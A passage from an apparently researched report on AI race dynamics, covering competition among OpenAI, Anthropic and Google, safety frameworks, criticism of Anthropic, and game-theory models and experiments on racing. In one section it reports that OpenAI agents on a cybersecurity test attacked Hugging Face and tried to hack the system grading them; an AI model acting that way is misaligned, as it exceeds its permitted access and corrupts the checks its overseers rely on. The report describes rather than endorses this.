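Pichai has since spoken warmly of being beaten. "Credit to OpenAI, they put it out first," he told a conference (The Hans India, *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously*). He also said he had been "excited because I knew the window had shifted" (City AM, *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*). His praise may have been easier to give because Google had survived the contest. By December 2025, Altman was declaring a "code red" over Google's Gemini 3 (Goldman, 2025).

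Competition has also changed what OpenAI and Anthropic build. Reuters' sources say that around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex. These changes are better evidence than ChatGPT's launch that rivalry improves products, because the companies changed what they were working on as well as when they released it.

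Critics of the race can cite the same history. Google had held back its chatbot partly as a safety precaution, but announced it about ten weeks after a competitor released one. The early chatbots made things up, but they did little serious harm, mostly because they were too weak to do things like break into other companies' computers. Rushing out a product because of a rumour would be much riskier with the models of 2026.

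### Is faster development safer?

Delaying AI also does harm. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a great many people would die because of a year's delay. Accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible, go further and argue that speed makes AI safer as well as more useful.

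Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, believes that developing technology will solve the problems it creates, according to *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026). Computer security offers some support for this view, because Mozilla can now fix the flaws that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox.

But the solution has to come before the damage, and Verdon's principle gives no reason to expect that it will. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents also tried to hack the system grading them. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet, and nobody has shown that defences will improve as quickly.

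Altman made a more specific argument in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. If developers wait, chips will become cheaper and more plentiful, and the first very capable AI could use them to improve very suddenly. Starting early would make the change more gradual and give people time to adjust. But racing companies also buy more chips, and the rapid growth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute spending suggests that competition is adding to the supply that worried Altman.

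Safety researchers also need capable models to study, which used to be a good argument for speed. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. Studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he writes, models had become an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger. He therefore sees safety research as a reason to pace development.

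Accelerationists also bring up China. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an opinion piece hostile to both Anthropic and its critics, claims that stopping the race would cede the future to China. Amodei likewise says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a reason for American developers as a group to stay ahead of Chinese ones, but it does not show that they need to race each other. They could in principle slow down together and keep some of their lead.

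### Would several developers keep one another in check?

OpenAI's founders were more concerned about the concentration of power than about speed. When they launched the organisation in December 2015, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have an AI superpower. In September 2017, Sutskever applied the same argument to Musk. He reminded Musk in an email that they had wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they feared Hassabis might create, and wrote that it would therefore be a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

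The French developer Mistral makes a similar argument. It told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was a risk too, according to *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral has an interest in saying so, because it gives away its models' weights and had just come last in a safety ranking, but that doesn't make it wrong. If one developer had the only strong model, it could set prices, choose who got access and decide which risks the public faced. Today a customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can go to OpenAI or Google and get a model that is at most a few months behind.

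However, having more developers also creates more chances for one of them to make a terrible mistake. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance per year (a made-up number) of losing control of a dangerous model. With one developer, the yearly risk is 2%. With five, if their mistakes are independent, it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. Rivals can oppose a company that abuses its power, but they may be unable to do anything about a catastrophic accident. The least careful developers matter most to this risk. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the ranking that Mistral objected to, gave failing grades to xAI and DeepSeek as well.

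Companies might also not stay roughly equal if recursive self-improvement lets one of them get far ahead of the rest. Competition would then stop protecting the public when the public really needed it.

A government with several AI suppliers doesn't have to accept any one supplier's conditions. This stops a private company from dictating to an elected government, but it also makes it harder for a company to refuse to do something it considers dangerous. The White House demanded that Anthropic drop some of its conditions on how the Defense Department could use its models, and the two sides were still fighting over this in court in November 2026, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

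### Do staff and customers reward safety?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes how safety could help a company win. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, X, and some researchers with offers from several companies choose Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because rivals start to behave better without anyone organising it.

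Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and the market then pushes others to adopt it. He stresses that the term doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

This could work, but only for some practices. Recruits must be able to see the practice from outside the company and care enough about it to turn down other offers. Rivals must also find it cheaper to adopt the practice than to pay recruits more. A published report on a model's dangers probably meets these conditions, since it costs little and everyone can read it. Delaying every release by three months probably wouldn't spread this way, because a rival that did the same might lose more customers than it gained researchers. Amodei's account is hard to check because he names no practice or company when describing how it works, and a company can become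 interested in a practice without adopting it.

There is better evidence that researchers like working at Anthropic. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described a "one-sided talent war" in which Anthropic was hiring top engineers away from both companies. When Meta began offering pay packages of $100 million in the summer of 2025, Amodei claimed that far fewer people left Anthropic than left other companies. Fortune (2025) quoted him saying on a podcast that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg".

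Anthropic's employees may have stayed because of safety, but money could also explain it. Fortune put the company's value at $61.5 billion at the time, and it was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public fifteen months later. Employees who expected even part of that growth had a good financial reason to keep their shares.

Some Anthropic researchers doubt that staff like them have made the company slow down. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, largely agreed, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He said that many people at AI developers desperately want to slow down,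 but that the companies continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that their competitors are less responsible. If cautious researchers reason like this, their preference for Anthropic makes it faster as well as more careful.

Amodei says only that a similar effect "sometimes" occurs with customers. Customers have reason to pay for some kinds of safety. A bank, for example, wants a model that won't leak its records or delete its files. But if a developer spends an extra month ensuring its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, everyone benefits, including people who never pay for it, so the bank has little reason to pay extra or wait. Customers will therefore probably reward reliability much more than protection against catastrophes.

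### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the protections for those levels. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that, in practice, Anthropic might have had to pause even while its competitors went ahead.

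OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own framework. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The three documents use different names and levels, but their design is much the same. Each company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. When critics attacked Anthropic in September 2026, a spokesperson was still pointing out that the company had been first, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

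The order in which the companies published their policies and the similarity between them both suggest copying, but the companies were also under outside pressure to publish. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and OpenAI announced the week before the summit that it was working on a framework. The nonprofit that became METR had helped Anthropic with its policy and publicly urged other developers to write similar ones. A few days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks by February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month, though xAI's was only a draft.

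Anthropic's example and METR's advice probably explain much of the shared design. Government pressure better explains the timing, especially for Meta and xAI, which published just in time for the deadline. The developers also faced a common problem, since all of their models were getting better at biology and programming, but that alone doesn't explain why Meta waited until the deadline. Copying a document is also easier than keeping its promises. In February 2026, Anthropic itself dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

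A more recent test came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators and Altman promised the same in reply. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and suggested that AI companies review one another's models, but he did not explicitly promise to admit evaluators to his own company, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026).

Altman's reply is consistent with a race to the top, but again there are other explanations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so the company badly needed to reassure people. Altman also said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Even if OpenAI would have done something anyway, Anthropic's announcement may have determined which measure OpenAI promised and how soon.

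The Future of Life Institute's index offers broader evidence on whether companies are competing on safety. In summer 2026 OpenAI led the risk assessment category because it ran a wider range of tests and worked more with outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall. These results are encouraging, although the index does not show why the companies improved. Over the same period xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Companies also copy each other when they relax their rules. The index's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

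### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

Amodei admits a "real tension" in his strategy. The race to the top works best for the leading company, which can do more to push the others to improve, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

ChatGPT's launch suggests that a company can speed up the race before it releases anything. In November 2022 Anthropic had no public product, but a rumour about its chatbot led OpenAI to hurry ChatGPT's release.

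On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a signed public attack on the company. The three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic has warned about self-improving AI, which people might lose control of or use to gain too much power, "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

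The signatories included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI with Musk. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that there were more than 1,000 by 24 November. Many think that companies are building AI too fast, but Verdon also signed, and Dellinger reports that Verdon fears Anthropic will use regulation to force its safety requirements on everyone else. People who favour competition as a check on power therefore signed alongside people who want the race to stop. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, as saying that they all recognised the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

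Dellinger thinks the statement was vague enough for almost anyone to sign. The statement offers no technical evidence that Claude is more dangerous than other models, and it acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. It singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

CAIS has more specific evidence for its accusation about self-improvement. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, which could give the company an advantage over competitors. Amodei had written in September that developers must pursue this process "very carefully, if at all". CAIS also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI safety bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

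City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Anthropic defended itself in September, after Coxon resigned, by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. In his November essay, Amodei says he believes Anthropic's existence makes AI less dangerous, because other developers adopt its methods and because it tells the public about the risks. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for the sake of its mission. He considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

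Amodei also proposes a law with speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. The limits would apply to Anthropic too, which partly answers the charge that he is racing towards something he fears. But Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the proposal appears to leave room for the partial version of self-improvement that Anthropic described to its investors.

The dispute also shows how weakly reputation can restrain a company. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share sale ever, so the statement evidently did not deter many investors. The people best able to judge a developer's safety may also depend on that developer for money. Hendrycks claims that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but felt they could not sign without risking their relationships or future funding. He named none of them, and he had an incentive to suggest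 that his support was wider than it looked. But if he is right, some of the people whose disapproval is supposed to drive the race to the top are keeping quiet.

Amodei compares Anthropic with an industry without it, while his critics compare it with what they think the danger requires. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a company can be the best available alternative and still not be good enough. Nobody can observe an industry without Anthropic, but the company has probably had both good and bad effects on safety. Without it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have taken longer to publish safety frameworks, and OpenAI would probably have released ChatGPT a few months later than it did.

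## Why might a race lead developers to take risks none of them wants?

A race to the bottom can start even if every developer would prefer to go slowly, because each expects the others to hurry. Philosophers and economists have built simple mathematical models of this situation, and researchers have had people and language models play it as a game. This work can help show which features of a race make it more dangerous, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

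### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect that chance, because those teams never finish building their AI.

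A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. A company can have high enmity without hating its rival, either because it would go bankrupt if it lost or because it sincerely believes the rival would misuse the AI.

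Suppose team A has a capability of 1.0 and team B has 0.8, both know this, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. B can beat that by setting its own safety just below 0.4, which gives it about a 40% chance of a prize worth 1, or about 0.4 on average. If B lets A win instead, it has a 60% chance of getting something worth 0.5, or 0.3 on average. B would rather win, so A has to cut its safety to stay ahead.

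A can stop cutting safety at 0.4. B would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and winning at that level would be worth no more to B than letting A win. So A wins the race, with a 60% chance of disaster. Both teams would have been better off if A had won with complete safety, because A's expected payoff would have been 1 instead of 0.4, and B's 0.5 instead of 0.2.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If A's lead were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. With the lead still at 0.2, an enmity of 1 would raise the chance to 80%, while an enmity of 0.2 would let A be completely safe. This is worrying for an industry in which the leaders are two or three months apart and each thinks the others are less responsible.

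Developers could lower the enmity even if they don't come to like each other. Bova and his co-authors added to the model a promise that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes, which makes losing less bad. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams think these donations are 40% as bad as a disaster. By their formula, an enmity of 0.5 then has the effect of about 0.31, and A's chance of causing a disaster falls from 60% to 36%. Google's stake in Anthropic might work similarly, because Google would share in the profits if Anthropic won.

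### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also asked what happens when teams know less about each other. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
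| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding more teams makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. The race is safer when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals, because they can't tell whether skipping a precaution would win it. A leader that sees a rival right behind it knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead.

But adding teams can sometimes lower the danger. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, a weak team is unlikely to win, and even less likely to win against many others. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, a race can also be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

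Real developers are closest to the bottom row of the table, since they can test each other's models on the day of release, though they can only guess at unreleased ones. Armstrong and colleagues warn that keeping progress secret, which their result might seem to favor, makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their model also covers only knowledge of capabilities. It leaves out the possibility that a developer would feel less need to cut corners if it could see how careful its rivals were being.

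### What makes cooperation easier?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) described the race to the bottom as a collective action problem in which all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to do better by being careless. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were all at OpenAI at the time.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five conditions that make cooperation between companies more likely. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, if they all benefit greatly when everyone is careful, and if they are all badly harmed when everyone is careless. It also helps if a company that is careful alone loses little and a company that is careless alone gains little.

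Some invented numbers show how these conditions fit together. Suppose two companies get 4 each if both are careful and 1 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 5. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever the other does, so even complete trust wouldn't make them cooperate. Now suppose a fine or a loss of customers reduces the 5 to 3. A company then does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. The distrust between Altman and Amodei therefore matters most if something else has already made it unprofitable to take advantage of a careful rival.

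Drug companies also want to be first to market, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for safety failures. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, the people it harms may never have bought it, and the damage could be larger than any company could pay for. Self-regulation can help if somebody enforces it. American nuclear operators inspect each other through an industry body with some success, possibly because a government regulator can punish those who fail.

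Being first may not be worth very much, in which case companies have little reason to race. Followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they end up ahead. Google was slow to release a chatbot and still caught up.

Companies also have less reason to cooperate if the race has an end. Companies that expect to compete for decades can punish a rival for cheating this year by refusing to cooperate next year, which gives each of them a reason not to cheat. If recursive self-improvement let one company pull far ahead in a few months, the others might never be able to punish it.

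### The prize and the shared danger

Armstrong's model puts everything that makes teams hurry into one number, enmity. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits it up. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, distinguishes a contest from a hazard externality. The contest is over commercial leadership, which a developer is more likely to win if it gets there early. The hazard externality is the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on others, and that it therefore ignores. If there are three equal developers and a catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three, a developer that speeds up is risking three companies but counts only the loss of its own. (The public would lose a lot too, but Gan leaves that out.)

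His model covers a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Compute doubles every six months.

Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more by the time its models become really dangerous. But it also spends more months with dangerous models in use. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of knowing more usually outweighs the risk from those extra months, but other assumptions can reverse this.

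He compares racing with a common rule, which sets the same research share for every developer at the level that is best for them as a group:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest, but the externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No externality, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
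| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(Gan doesn't give the 37 months, but it follows from his formula for arrival dates.)

The common rule is the one the developers would choose for their own profit, ignoring the public's losses, if it bound them all. So in this model they race through the takeoff in a year and a half, with a 75% chance of destroying their own companies, even though they would all prefer to spend almost six years on it.

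Suppose a developer in a race is deciding whether to wait one more month to reduce danger. Waiting lowers its expected value by 0.25% because it gets its money later, and by another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. The reduction in danger therefore has to be worth at least 2.75% to the developer. But two-thirds of the safety benefit goes to its rivals, so the total benefit has to be three times as large, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, nobody loses position by waiting and the group counts the whole benefit, so a benefit of 0.25% is enough.

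### Which pressure matters more?

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule, and the share of that gap the contest seems to explain depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. If he removes the contest first, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, which is 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If he removes the externality first, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

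The answer depends on the order because the two pressures multiply each other. When a developer ignores two-thirds of the danger, every private reason to hurry, including the prize, has three times the effect. Dividing the result between the two pressures is a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Gan averages the two orders and gets 65%, but this figure is a convention, not a measurement.

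The individual results are more useful than the percentages. A law that made each developer pay for all the damage it caused would roughly correspond to removing the externality in the model. That still leaves a 33% chance of catastrophe, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Removing the contest would lower the risk further, but it is hard to see how anyone could stop customers from preferring the company with the best AI model.

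Gan also tried making every developer devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%. Racing developers respond by taking compute away from customers and putting all the remaining 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule on speed also applies. He therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits and sets no speed limit, will not slow the race.

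A shorter delay would also reduce the risk much less than the full common rule. If the developers could agree to delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the lowest chance of catastrophe they could achieve would be 47%.

### Slowing down alone and publishing everything

Suppose one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06% while the other two remain free to choose their own levels. They cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. By Gan's formulas, the restrained developer's chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in eighty.

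In this model, unilateral restraint does some good, but the company that practises it gives up almost everything. Gan finds that rivals respond to small acts of restraint by slowing down if the prize is very large compared with what every survivor keeps, and by speeding up if it is smaller.

His most surprising result is that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no contest. The externality would also disappear, because each developer's research would bring everyone's arrival forward a little instead of bringing its own forward a lot. The developer would get a third of the usual time saving and still face the same added danger, so it would have less reason to take the risk.

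This is compatible with Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, because that finding is about knowing a rival's progress, which makes a team nervous when the rival is close behind. The information here is the rival's methods, and a team that has those has nothing to catch up on.

Nothing like this exists now. Companies that release open-weight models still keep much of their research private, and even a short delay in publishing would revive part of the contest. Publication would also help foreign competitors, an effect Gan leaves out. His model covers only catastrophes caused by the developers' own AI systems, so it excludes the danger from criminals who would read the same papers.

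### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan calls his numbers illustrative. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Gan himself assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research and that the prize is half of everything the developers stand to gain, and nobody has measured either share.

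He also inferred the value of an early lead rather than measuring it. He assumed how fast developers race, worked out how much of that speed the other pressures could explain, and attributed the rest to the contest. That attribution requires a one-year lead to multiply a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, which is plausible. But the contest's large role follows partly from his assumption that developers race very hard.

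The results also depend heavily on how dangerous a fast takeoff is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if he removes it second. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, impatience and the externality are enough to make developers race at full speed, so the contest explains none of the gap.

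Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for very bad outcomes. Gan points out that the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an overall estimate, which also covers futures without such a takeoff. Still, anyone who thinks the danger is around 10% shouldn't rely on his finding that the prize is the main problem.

### How many competitors are too many?

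With two developers instead of three, Gan's model gives a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four or five it gives 81%, because every developer then puts all the compute it can into capability research. These figures assume that adding developers doesn't make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. If each new developer does add its own danger, developers may race a little less hard, but the total risk still rises in all the cases he calculated.

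Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Their industry has a fixed pool of resources, whereas in Gan's model a new developer brings its own compute. Each firm divides its part of the pool between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed and less into safety.

They also find that each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, the race is so dangerous that reaching AGI is worth less than nothing to them, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt firms just as much if they dropped out while others kept racing, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This may be one reason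 some executives warn about AI while building it, and ask for regulation that would bind them along with everyone else.

The critical number of firms also determines whether limiting developers' resources reduces the danger. Giving every firm more compute always makes AGI arrive sooner, but if there are few firms, they also spend more on safety, and the danger falls. Restricting chips could therefore increase the danger when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many. Nobody knows whether five leading American developers would be above or below the critical number.

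The two models differ somewhat on unilateral restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, that depends on the size of the prize, and a firm that slows drastically gives up nearly all its chance of winning.

If the founders' quarrels did turn three leading American developers into five, the damage in Gan's model is a modest rise, from 75% to 81%, because three developers already race very hard. A quarrel that turned two developers into three would have done much more damage.

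### People playing the race

Modellers assume that players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round both chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The round also paid them points:

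| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was further ahead at the end got 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this depended on how often that player had chosen Unsafe, and its maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

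At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always safe can expect about 59 points each over nine rounds, and two who are always unsafe can expect about 7 each. But if one player is always safe, the other can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once, at a 10% risk, for an expected 99 points. So both players do much better if both are safe, but each is tempted to choose Unsafe once. At a maximum risk of 10%, this isn't really a dilemma, because two players who are always unsafe do slightly better than two who are always safe.

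The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. The difference between these groups, in standard deviations, was 0.03. People's general willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured before the game, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later. It chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the statistics are clear.)

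They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In a simple regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In the type of regression they had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the ratio was only about 1.3 and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

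The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that players who fall behind take more risks. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). When the researchers left the player's first move out of the regression, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The estimates also suggest that players who had been unsafe in the previous round were slightly more likely to be unsafe again if they were ahead.

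Falling behind is also hard to separate from other explanations. A player can fall behind in this game only by choosing Unsafe less often than the rival, so the players who were behind were also more cautious and had faced more reckless opponents. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions don't establish causes. We can reasonably conclude only that many people will take large risks in a race even when both players would do much better by being safe, and that a rival's recklessness probably encourages them.

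### Language models playing the race

In August 2026 a group that included both researchers repeated the game with language models as players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, kept the same payoffs and compared how often each player chose Unsafe in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
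| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Two small OpenAI models are 37 points apart, so the character of each company is unlikely to explain the results by itself. Similar averages can also come from different strategies. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but a different mix of strategies. People used every style of play that the researchers identified, while most of the models used only a few.

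In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano's choices seemed consistent with a fear of falling behind. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when the researchers told it that it was running a company with a risk-loving boss, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading. Since one sentence in the instructions can reverse this tendency, it isn't good evidence about how competitors behave in general.

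The models may also not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. When they showed it the arithmetic for each move, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%. The stronger models probably follow the game better, but the researchers didn't run the same test on them. They describe all their results as exploratory.

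### What the games leave out

In both experiments, a player's unsafe choices endanger only that player. The main worry about AI is that one company's mistake could hurt everybody. The experiments leave out this hazard externality, which is half of Gan's explanation. People might be more careful if their recklessness could ruin a stranger, or less careful if a stranger would share the loss.

The players were also anonymous and met for one short game. Altman, Amodei and Musk have known each other for years and can call each other and sign contracts. This could make cooperation easier, though their history might also make it harder. None of the games includes the pressures their companies face from employees who can resign, customers who can leave and governments that can step in.

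The developers in Gan's model care only about what they own at the end of the takeoff, not the revenue they earn along the way. Counting that revenue could change his results in either direction. Anthropic, which is short of compute, might earn more for a while if it moved chips from research to serving customers, which would make slowing down easier than Gan assumes. But it has to meet its spending commitments, and it may not be able to if customers move to a rival with a better AI model.

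All of these models also assume that the competitors agree about the danger. Real developers disagree, and nobody can measure the danger well enough to settle the argument. If one company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% and another thinks it is 25%, the first may be happy with a pace that the second considers far too dangerous. The second may then speed up to avoid losing to a company it considers reckless. In that case, only the second company is taking a risk it doesn't want, and only the second would be persuaded to slow down by a promise that everyone else will.

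## What has competition done to the companies' safety promises?

The leading companies have published safety frameworks since 2023, and some have become weaker over time, as we would expect if racing makes developers careless. But in 2026 Anthropic kept its strongest model off the open market for two months, and OpenAI twice stopped training its best models while its rivals carried on.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

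The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, probably contained the strictest promise any frontier developer had made. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels and, according to PC Gamer, wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

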